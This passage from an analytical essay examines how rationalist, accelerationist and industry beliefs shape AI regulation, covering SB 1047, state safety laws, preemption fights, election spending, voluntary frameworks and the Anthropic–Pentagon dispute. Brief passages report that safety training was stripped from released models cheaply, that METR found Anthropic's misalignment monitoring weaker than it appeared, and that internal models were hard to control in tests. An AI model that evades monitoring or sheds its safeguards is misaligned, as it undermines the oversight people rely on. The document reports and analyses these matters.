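Others had seen the idea do harm. One man's friend threatened suicide and told him her life was his responsibility, and he got away only by deciding that her life was her own responsibility. Another asked whether he was now responsible for every problem nobody else would solve. Defenders answered that people choose which problems to take on, and that taking one on doesn't excuse them from ordinary moral rules. The second condition matters because a person who thinks only she can prevent a disaster will be tempted to make exceptions for herself.

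Heroic responsibility can also lead people to build institutions. Morel helped found the Congo Reform Association in 1904, which lobbied Parliament for years. Yudkowsky helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which relies on individual donors. He explained in *Living in an Inadequate World* that this funding let its researchers work on long, risky projects instead of competing to publish in the best journals. This solves one problem with universities, but the researchers also lose some of the outside criticism that journals provide.

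### What LessWrong's surveys show

LessWrong has surveyed its users in most years since 2009. The table shows the percentage of respondents who chose each of the most popular political labels in four of the surveys.

| Survey | Responses | Liberal | Libertarian | Social democrat or socialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,090 | 34.5 | 32.3 | 26.6 |
| 2022 | 186 | 27.3 | 33.9 | 23.0 |
| 2023 | 558 | 32.3 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
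| 2024 | 279 | 36.4 | 27.5 | 20.5 |

Libertarians have consistently been a large minority, but 2022 is the only year in the table when they came first. In *2022 Survey Results*, the organiser admitted to a mistake in the politics question that let people write in their own answers, and some liberals may have done so. The libertarians' lead was only 11 people, which could easily have been chance even in a random sample, and the respondents were volunteers. Nearly all answered in the first week, so they were probably unusually keen readers of the site.

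The 2022 respondents leaned slightly towards lower taxes (2.7 on a scale where 5 meant higher taxes) and more clearly towards a basic income (3.7 out of 5). Like the technology founders surveyed in 2017, they seem to have liked markets without wanting a minimal state. A political label also doesn't show how much someone trusts a regulator or a university, since a social democrat who has read *Inadequate Equilibria* may trust such institutions less than a libertarian who hasn't.

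### Accelerationists

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began on Twitter in 2022, partly as a mocking reply to effective altruism. Its best-known founder posted as "Beff Jezos" until December 2023, when *Forbes* identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and was starting an AI chip company. Verdon and his co-founders argued that physics favours systems that capture and use more energy, that markets and technology together form one such system, and that people should help it grow. They had no special attachment to intelligence remaining biological.

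Carlsmith traces the extreme version of accelerationism to the philosopher Nick Land, but thinks very few accelerationists would accept all of Land's views. Many believe only that growth is usually good and that the case for expecting catastrophe is weak. Carlsmith answers the extreme version with the old objection that what wins is not always good. He adds that if the universe has a direction, it is towards disorder, which increases without anyone's help.

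Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023) names Beff Jezos among its "patron saints", but relies more on economics than on physics. Andreessen borrows Hayek's case against central planning. He adds that sellers who disappoint customers have to improve or leave the market, and that technology can solve the problems technology causes. He thinks institutions that don't face market competition have no reason to improve. He therefore counts monopolies and cartels as enemies, as well as bureaucracies and once-vigorous institutions that he believes have decayed.

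The argument works best for mistakes that customers notice and survive. A company with poor translation software will lose business to a better one. But if a company's AI helps a stranger make a dangerous virus, most of the victims won't be its customers, and its competitors may have taken the same risk. A catastrophe that killed most people would leave few to learn from it. Andreessen's main response to this last possibility is to include "existential risk" in a list of ideas that he says are used to demoralise society.

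His claim that slowing AI causes deaths has the same structure as the argument about the drug regulator's "invisible graveyard". Suppose a one-year delay would cause a million deaths that AI could have prevented. The delay saves lives on balance only if it lowers the chance of a disaster that kills all 8 billion people by more than 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points. If AI would have prevented every death in the world that year, about 60 million, the threshold rises to 0.75 percentage points.

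People who put the risk of extinction at several per cent will find those thresholds low. An accelerationist can reply that nobody can measure such small changes in risk, or that delay might increase the danger by giving a less careful country the lead. These are the real points of disagreement, and the manifesto barely discusses them. Andreessen is right that delay has victims, but the calculation also has to include any reduction in the risk of extinction that delay brings.

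### Decentralised defence

Vitalik Buterin agreed with much of the manifesto. In *My Techno-Optimism* (November 2023), he wrote that technology had done enormous good and that delaying it usually does a lot of harm. But he thought AI might be an exception, because it could become a new kind of mind that displaces humans. He also feared that attempts to prevent this would put a single company or government in charge of everyone. In nine Twitter polls, he had asked his followers whether they would rather delay advanced AI by ten years or let one group monopolise it. Each poll named a different group, and a majority chose delay every time. His followers are not a representative sample, but many of them presumably dislike both regulation and delay.

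Buterin called his alternative *d/acc*, in which the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. It aims to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. He pointed to Switzerland, whose mountains helped it to stay independent and govern itself locally. Good air filters and early detection of new viruses might give everyone similar protection, so that governments would have less reason to watch or confine people. Secure software would similarly help protect computers, and better ways of checking facts online would help protect public debate.

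Buterin's distrust is more constructive than e/acc's because he proposes alternatives to the institutions he distrusts. But research that helps defenders can also help attackers, and it can be hard to tell in advance which it will help more. His defences also need the sort of shared funding that Olson thought large groups would fail to provide, because people who don't pay for something like clean air in a public building still benefit from it. Buterin knows this, and has spent years working on schemes that use a common fund to match small donations to public goods.

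By January 2025 he had concluded that defence might not be ready in time. He proposed making AI developers and users liable for the harm they cause. As a fallback, he suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless they received fresh electronic signatures every week from three international bodies. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so the bodies couldn't favour one country or company. The design is meant to make a powerful institution safe by giving it very few choices. Someone would still have to create the three bodies and persuade every major chip maker to obey them.

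### Open weights

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, change it and keep using it even if its developer objects. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who met online in 2020, began by trying to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3, which outsiders could use only on OpenAI's terms. The group released the weights of several smaller models.

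Jeremy Howard, a researcher who has taught AI to a very large online audience, gave the political argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He reasoned that if AI becomes extremely powerful, whoever has full access to the best models will have great power over everyone else. Licensing would limit that access to a few companies and governments, and people who want more power would then try to control them. He preferred to let many people study the models and build defences. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar case in 2024 when Meta released a large model, though he also said Meta didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed system, as it had depended on Apple's phones.

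The argument descends from the one for open-source software, and the right to fork protects users of AI models too. A hospital that runs its own copy won't lose it when the developer changes its prices. But having a copy doesn't enable users to train the next model, which may cost billions of dollars, so they still depend on a company's willingness to release it. In 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. The main objection is that a developer that discovers a danger after release can't withdraw every copy. Researchers have also removed the safety training from released models for a few hundred dollars or less. Howard's case is therefore strongest for models that could not do catastrophic harm, but concentrated control also matters least for those models.

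### Building it first

OpenAI's founders feared concentrated power and believed they should build AI before someone worse did. Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company made many of their emails public. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed a laboratory that would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment".

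OpenAI's announcement in December 2015 described a non-profit research company that did not need to make money for investors. The founders wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and that people should share it as widely as was safe. Its certificate of incorporation promised to make technology open source "when applicable".

This openness had limits from early on. Alexander had criticised the plan in his essay *Should AI Be Open?*, arguing that sharing everything could help the least careful developer. In January 2016 someone forwarded the essay to the founders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company should become less open as it got closer to success and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk agreed.

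The founders soon questioned whether they could trust one another. In September 2017, during discussions about creating a for-profit company, Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (an AI as capable as people at most tasks). They reminded him that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an AI dictatorship. In the same email, they told Altman that they didn't fully understand his motives either. Musk left the board in February 2018.

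The reasoning that led to OpenAI holds only if someone will build the technology whatever anyone else does, the first builder will have lasting influence, existing leaders are not safe enough, and the new group would be safer and stay that way. Each premise is plausible, but every careful group can apply the same reasoning to the others. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the front. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Sutskever started another company in 2024. If each new laboratory makes the others hurry, people who set out to escape one of Alexander's traps have made it worse.

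Good judgement may not be enough to prevent a harmful system from being built. If building a system is a mistake, and each of five independent groups has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking that it should go ahead, the chance that at least one makes this error is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues named this the "unilateralist's curse". They suggested that groups should hold back unless others with the same information agree, which requires some way for rivals to consult one another.

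The first premise is also largely self-fulfilling, because if every capable group believes that it can't prevent the technology from being built, each will build it. But the premise was plausible in 2015. Google had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind the year before, and no government was trying to stop Google or anyone else from building the technology.

### The board that fired Altman

OpenAI tried to guard against its own founders with an institution, the board of its non-profit. When OpenAI created a company in 2019 to raise money, the board kept control of it, and the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in. OpenAI warned them to treat their investment like a donation. In theory, the board could refuse a profitable product or fire the chief executive for the sake of humanity.

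On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave few details. Over 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many also had a financial reason to want him back, because a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion was now in doubt. Within five days, the directors agreed to his return, and most of them lost their seats.

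The board had acted within its legal powers, but it lost because the company's value lay in employees who could leave together. Hirschman worried that exit would weaken voice, but here the threat of exit was the most effective voice anyone had, and employees used it to overrule the body that was supposed to represent the public. The directors also helped their opponents by saying so little about why they had fired Altman. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman had not told it that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. Sutskever testified in Musk's case that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. A law firm that the new board hired found that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, and that Altman's conduct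 had not required his removal.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which its non-profit would have given up control. Former employees and charities objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who protect charitable assets, questioned the company. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in charge. The restructuring it completed that October removed the limit on investors' profits and created a new company whose directors the non-profit appoints. The non-profit held about 26% of the new company's shares and Microsoft held about 27%. Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that directors would put the mission ahead of shareholders' profits in decisions about safety and security.

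The founders had designed a private institution because they did not expect governments to manage AI well. Two elected state officials used charity law, which is centuries old, to save part of that design. But a non-profit whose wealth consists largely of the company's shares may be reluctant to do anything that lowers their value.

### Can safety be finished?

AI safety researchers have mostly treated safety as the technical problem of making a very capable system do what people intend. Some people within the field think this leaves out the harder part. They argue that many organisations will run many AI systems for a long time and keep changing them. A system that was safe last year may be dangerous with new tools or a new owner. Aviation safety, for example, depends on inspectors, accident investigators and pilot training as well as good engines, and nobody expects that work to end.

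These critics also point out that an AI that perfectly obeys its owner doesn't settle conflicts between owners. Jan Kulveit and colleagues took this further in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does that work, institutions could slowly stop serving people even if no machine ever disobeys.

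Others in the field reply that very capable AI would change coordination. They think such systems will probably arrive within a few decades. If people fail to control them, they argue, today's institutions won't matter, and if people succeed, they will have help from AI far more competent than any current official. Proponents also say that being smarter would solve most coordination problems, so humanity has to get through a limited period of danger rather than maintain safety institutions forever. They care whether institutions make good decisions and don't necessarily want a small group to take over, but they expect institutions to change greatly, as they did with the internet and the spread of democracy.

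The two sides differ on at least three premises: how soon and how far AI will surpass people, whether a single handover of control will be decisive or many separate systems will keep competing, and whether coordination fails mainly because people lack intelligence. The third is the easiest to examine. Intelligent people can also fail to coordinate. Tullock's farmers fully understood their situation when they voted to repair their own roads at everyone's expense, and two brilliant negotiators can still want the same piece of land.

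But intelligence could help with some causes of failure. AI systems might check whether a country is keeping a treaty, or find a bargain among a thousand people who could never have met to discuss it. They might also be able to prove to each other how they will behave, which humans can't do. They would easily solve the classified-advert problem. The road repairs would still need a rule about who may spend whose money, and somebody to choose and enforce it.

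Even someone who accepts the reply has reason to care about institutions now, because people will decide who builds the systems and what those systems will value in the decades before the handover. The critics also think it is dangerous to believe that ordinary institutions are bound to lose control. A person who is sure of this may feel free to ignore or deceive those institutions, and may help cause the loss of control.

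### Effective altruists who built institutions

Effective altruism overlaps with the rationalist community, but some of its members have worked mainly through institutions. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to the movement, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received a board seat, hoping to influence the laboratory's approach to safety. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which advises American officials on AI and other technologies. Other effective altruists helped establish the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at Oxford, and a fellowship that pays for experts to work in Congress and federal agencies.

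Toner came from this part of the movement. She worked at the Georgetown centre while she was on OpenAI's board, and when she lost confidence in Altman, she acted through a formal vote. Most people with her background seem to think that governments understand AI poorly, but have responded by training officials and paying for research that officials can use. Srinivasan considered this kind of ordinary reform a waste of time.

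Critics of the industry often overlook such differences. Belsunces Gonçalves classes longtermism as a strand of cyberlibertarianism and argues that it lets investors present extreme risks as a moral duty. Some investors may use it that way, but longtermist donors have also paid to make government better at handling AI. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) places transhumanists, rationalists and effective altruists in an "AI cult". She says its believers now have power and are using it to dismantle the institutions that protect everyone else. Musk, her main example, did lead the effort to cut federal agencies in 2025. But Yudkowsky, whose community she includes, has asked governments for an international treaty to stop the most advanced AI development. Such a treaty would need stronger institutions than any that now exist.

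## How these beliefs affect positions on AI regulation

Yudkowsky's call for a treaty shows that people who distrust institutions may still want governments to control AI. A person's financial stake might predict which AI laws she will support better than her distrust of institutions does. If an investor dislikes regulation and also owns shares in AI companies, either one could explain her position. The most useful cases for separating the two are people whose beliefs and financial interests favor different laws.

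### SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, and be able to shut a model down completely. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage, and the state could have sued them if they didn't. Wiener said he was mostly asking the large companies to do what they had already promised.

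OpenAI wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should deal with risks to national security. Meta argued that companies would stop releasing model weights if they could be liable for what strangers did with them. Google, Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator also opposed the bill, and the two investors said it would hurt start-ups. Some researchers agreed. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford feared that universities and small companies would lose access to open models, and Andrew Ng wanted the state to regulate harmful uses rather than the technology. Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, so not all of its opponents were libertarians.

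Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research led to modern AI, supported the bill as a minimum safeguard against dangerous models. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in favour. Anthropic asked Wiener to drop a proposed state agency and to limit the state's power to penalise a company before any harm occurred. After Wiener made many of these changes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he was not certain.

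Elon Musk said that supporting SB 1047 was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill, which would have covered his own company, xAI. Self-interest might explain this, since xAI was then behind OpenAI and a law that slowed the leaders might have helped it, but the law would have slowed xAI too. His opinion of government explains his position even less well, since within months he was cutting federal agencies. His fear of AI explains it much better. In 2017 he had urged American governors to regulate AI before a disaster happened. But Musk doesn't support all AI regulation. In late 2025 xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, which has little to do with preventing catastrophes.

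Self-interest explains Meta's position well, but it explains the position of the employees who signed the letter less well, since many of them owned shares in the companies that the bill would have restrained. The bill would have applied to hardly any start-ups, because so few could afford a $100 million training run, but many had an indirect interest because they were building products on models that Meta gave away. Some supporters had interests too. Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, had co-founded a company that tested AI systems for safety, and he gave up his shares after critics complained.

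People's positions on SB 1047 seem to have depended more on how dangerous they thought AI was than on how well they thought governments worked. Beliefs about the danger may depend in turn on where someone works. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought the fears were exaggerated, and outsiders can't tell whether he would have thought so at a university. Hinton had left Google in 2023 so he could talk freely about the risks.

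Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones could be dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), published by the technology trade association CCIA, summarises his concern that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk.

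### The laws that passed

Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. The table draws on KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) and on *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which CSIS, a Washington research institute, compares state and international rules.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
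|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must be able to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outside check | Yearly audit | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used one | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used one | Yearly audit from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | Start of 2027 |

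All three laws require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the laws define as the risk of one incident causing more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The full duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The AI bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law, SB 53. For a few weeks in the summer of 2025, SB 53 would also have required outside evaluators, but legislators removed that requirement. CSIS concludes that the strictest proposals failed and that those resembling what companies already did became law.

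Anthropic published a proposed framework in 2025 specifically to influence legislators and later endorsed SB 53, which a critic could take as proof that the industry wrote its own rules. But Stigler thought industries most wanted regulation to protect them from newcomers, and these laws exempt nearly all newcomers. The laws also go further than voluntary promises, because a company can no longer quietly abandon its safety plan and can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. AEI is a free-market institute, yet its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

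### Whether states should regulate AI at all

The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports that SB 53 immediately became a target in Washington. Opponents of state laws mainly rely on *preemption*, in which a national law overrides state or local laws on the same subject. Republicans had already tried to include a ten-year ban on state AI laws in the 2025 budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to be created to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal money from states whose AI laws his administration considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal attempt at preemption since then.

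Members of Congress then tried to exchange preemption for federal rules. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of the leading laboratories. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and unions and consumer advocates opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) adds that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its sponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set uniform national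 standards for audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers.

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of this. Democrats had won control of the next Congress in November. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) noted that many members of the new Congress wanted strict AI rules but would need a law that could survive Trump's veto. Londono saw this as a chance for light federal regulation that deals with the main concerns, which is a more moderate position than a general presumption against regulators would produce.

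Some of the investors who have praised competition between jurisdictions are paying for a campaign to preempt state AI laws with a federal one. This is hard to reconcile with a belief in exit, the freedom to leave one jurisdiction for another. If competition between governments is good, fifty states with different AI laws should be better than one national rulebook, since a founder who dislikes California's laws can move to Texas. The investors' interests easily explain their support for preemption, because one light federal law is cheaper to follow than fifty state laws.

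Critics of separate state AI laws argue that a company normally offers the same model everywhere, so California's law affects people in Texas who can't vote in California. Nor can the company avoid that law by moving its offices if it still wants Californian customers. KPMG thinks the three state laws could become a national standard in practice. The critics' argument is a good one against contradictory state laws, but it supports a strict national law just as well as a lenient one.

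The Trump administration's opposition to regulation also had limits. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. The White House considered requiring companies to prove that such models were safe before releasing them, but the order it issued in June made the process voluntary. The same month, CSIS reports, the government used export controls to bar everyone except American citizens from using Mythos or another Anthropic model, Fable. This restriction was more drastic than anything in SB 53.

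Trump's supporters are also divided over AI, although the social conservatives and technology leaders among them both distrusted federal agencies. Ehrett (2026) argues in *The Tech–Trad Alliance* that the two groups had briefly united around cutting the federal bureaucracy, but that AI exposed their incompatible ideas of what a human being is.

### The "Little Tech" argument

In *The Little Tech Agenda* (July 2024), Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz argued that bad government policy was the greatest threat to start-ups, because large companies can afford to comply with complicated rules and may even want them. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was damaging start-ups.

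Suppose complying with an AI law costs every company $5 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.025% of it on compliance, while one with $20 million would spend 25%. Such a law would protect the larger company from the smaller one. But if the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the smaller company pays nothing, and no company pays more than 1% of its revenue. So the argument that regulation protects large companies from smaller ones is strong against rules that apply to everyone but weak against SB 53, as Amodei pointed out when he answered Sacks.

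The argument that AI regulation hurts start-ups has some force. Start-ups depend on larger developers for their models, so a law that discouraged companies from releasing weights would hurt start-ups even if it never mentioned them. States also regulate uses of AI, such as hiring, often without a high threshold for coverage. Trump relied on this argument in his order, claiming that a patchwork of state rules would be hardest on start-ups, according to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*.

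Small companies don't all want the policies that Andreessen and Horowitz advocate on their behalf. The Little Tech Association, which has about 200 member companies, including Yelp, Y Combinator and the encrypted email provider Proton, is more worried about the power of the largest technology companies. According to Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power*, one of its first acts was to ask the government not to ban Chinese open models. It also commissioned a poll in July 2026 in which 68% of American adults supported using existing antitrust laws against technology companies. Antitrust enforcement requires a strong regulator, so a start-up worried mainly about Google may need more government than one worried mainly about the burden of complying with regulation.

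### Money in the 2026 elections

The super PAC Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not donate to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. One of the group's strategists, quoted by Fox News, said it supports "pro-innovation candidates who understand the need for a national regulatory framework". In practice this means light federal rules that override state laws. Andreessen and Horowitz eventually gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors.

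Andreessen's political spending has had a more ordinary aim than his manifesto, which is to get a favourable law through Congress.

Public First, a rival network, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections. Fortune (2026) reported that by June, groups that favoured regulation had spent nearly $28 million on the year's elections, and those that wanted more freedom for developers had spent $22 million. So the industry was spending heavily on both sides. Anthropic already does much of what stricter rules would require, so they would burden it less than some rivals, but they would still restrict its most profitable products.

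The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future could claim to have punished a legislator for writing an AI law, but the candidate who beat him was no more sympathetic to its position.

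After that, the spenders became cautious. Sledge calculated that, by late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. Many voters were angry about data centres and afraid for their jobs. Leading the Future's main exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Voters also sided against data centres in 40 of the 41 ballot measures about them that day.

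The industry's super PACs spent $79 million on the contests for 68 congressional seats. The number of victories overstates what this spending achieved. Leading the Future copied its methods from the cryptocurrency fund Fairshake, which claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was already the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. It is also hard to know what the AI money's successes meant, because some of the advertisements never mentioned AI (The Texas Tribune, 2026). If the strategists had expected voters to share their distrust of AI regulation, they would presumably have mentioned it. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

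Financial interest seems to explain who spends money on these elections, since most of the large donors named here run or invest in AI companies. It explains less well which side they take, and belief may account for some of that choice. OpenAI's president and Anthropic's chief executive sell similar products but paid for opposing campaigns.

### Voluntary frameworks

Many people in AI companies would rather rely on promises that the companies write themselves. Anthropic published the first well-known framework of this kind in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to decide in advance which risks would be intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Twenty companies have now signed. A typical framework names dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build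 a biological weapon, and describes how the company will test for them and what safeguards it will add if it finds them.

Hayek's argument about local knowledge offers some support for flexible regulatory frameworks. A laboratory's staff know much more about a new model than a regulator does, and they can change a test within days. CSIS thinks companies prefer flexible frameworks because they want to make their own decisions, and doesn't assume that they want to avoid safety measures.

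The weakness of voluntary safety commitments is that the company making them usually judges its own compliance and can also rewrite them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to stop training a model if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that stopping alone would achieve little while its competitors continued. This is Olson's collective-action problem, since a promise by one laboratory does not make the others stop.

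Outside reviewers are a partial answer. In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published a review of the part of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR wrote that Anthropic's report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

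Anthropic deserves some credit for giving a critic access to material it had kept from the public. But a reassurance that depends on limited capabilities weakens as models improve. METR also could not make Anthropic do anything. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but they test whether a company has followed its framework, so a company with a poor framework could still pass.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

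Anthropic wanted assurances that the US Defense Department would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

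One can read the dispute as a private company checking the state. The cypherpunks thought that people who build a technology should refuse to make it a tool of surveillance, and liberals of many kinds agree that a government should not be able to force a supplier to help it. If the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's terms, it could have bought another company's model, but it went much further and punished Anthropic for proposing them.

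On the other reading, Anthropic was claiming an authority that belongs to the public. Voters can hold elected officials, but not Anthropic's managers, accountable for how the armed forces fight. An aircraft manufacturer doesn't normally decide which missions its planes fly. If every supplier attached its own conditions, national policy would depend on who had written the software, and another company might impose conditions that Anthropic's admirers would hate.

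Which reading is right depends partly on what the law already forbids. A condition that only repeats existing law takes no decision away from elected officials, but a company that forbids something the law permits is making policy, at least for its own product. Both readings are partly right for now, though Congress could settle the matter by deciding which uses of AI in weapons and surveillance are acceptable.

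The dispute is stronger evidence of belief than most corporate statements, because Anthropic's position put a contract worth up to $200 million and other government business at risk. The refusal may also have attracted customers and staff who admired it, so self-interest can't be ruled out. Whatever its motives, Anthropic responded through an institution by going to court.

### Agreeing to slow down

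OpenAI's position has changed several times. In 2023 it advocated licences for the most powerful models. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only when they can show adequate safeguards. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

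One proposed agreement would track progress by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. A laboratory could not train a model below a set perplexity until it had met the agreement's conditions.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also expected a perplexity limit to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. A company could then stay within the limit while making its models much better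 at carrying out tasks.

The proposal comes from people who had thought someone would build advanced AI no matter what they did. Their employees may have influenced them. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, and others want training to stop. Both companies' internal models are far more powerful than the ones they sell and have been hard to control in tests. New evidence of danger can change a sincere person's mind, so OpenAI's reversals don't prove that it follows only its interests.

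A sceptic would say that the leading companies lose little if everyone has to stop at the same point. Brockman's donations also cast doubt on a simple change of mind, because in the same year he helped fund the largest campaign for light regulation. The donations and the proposal are compatible if he trusts laboratories to restrain one another more than he trusts legislators to do it. But as with any voluntary agreement between competitors, a company could gain an advantage by secretly exceeding the limit, or by refusing to join and exceeding it openly. Companies that agree to hold back their products may also risk breaking antitrust law. Governments would probably need to check compliance and bring in the laboratories that refused to join.

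Anthropic's draft law shows a similar gap between accepting the need for limits and giving someone the power to impose them. Politico published the confidential bill on 16 October, after Anthropic circulated it in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which would be very difficult if METR is right about how little current methods can detect. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten. The text is consistent both with Anthropic protecting itself and with Anthropic looking for something that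 Trump would sign.

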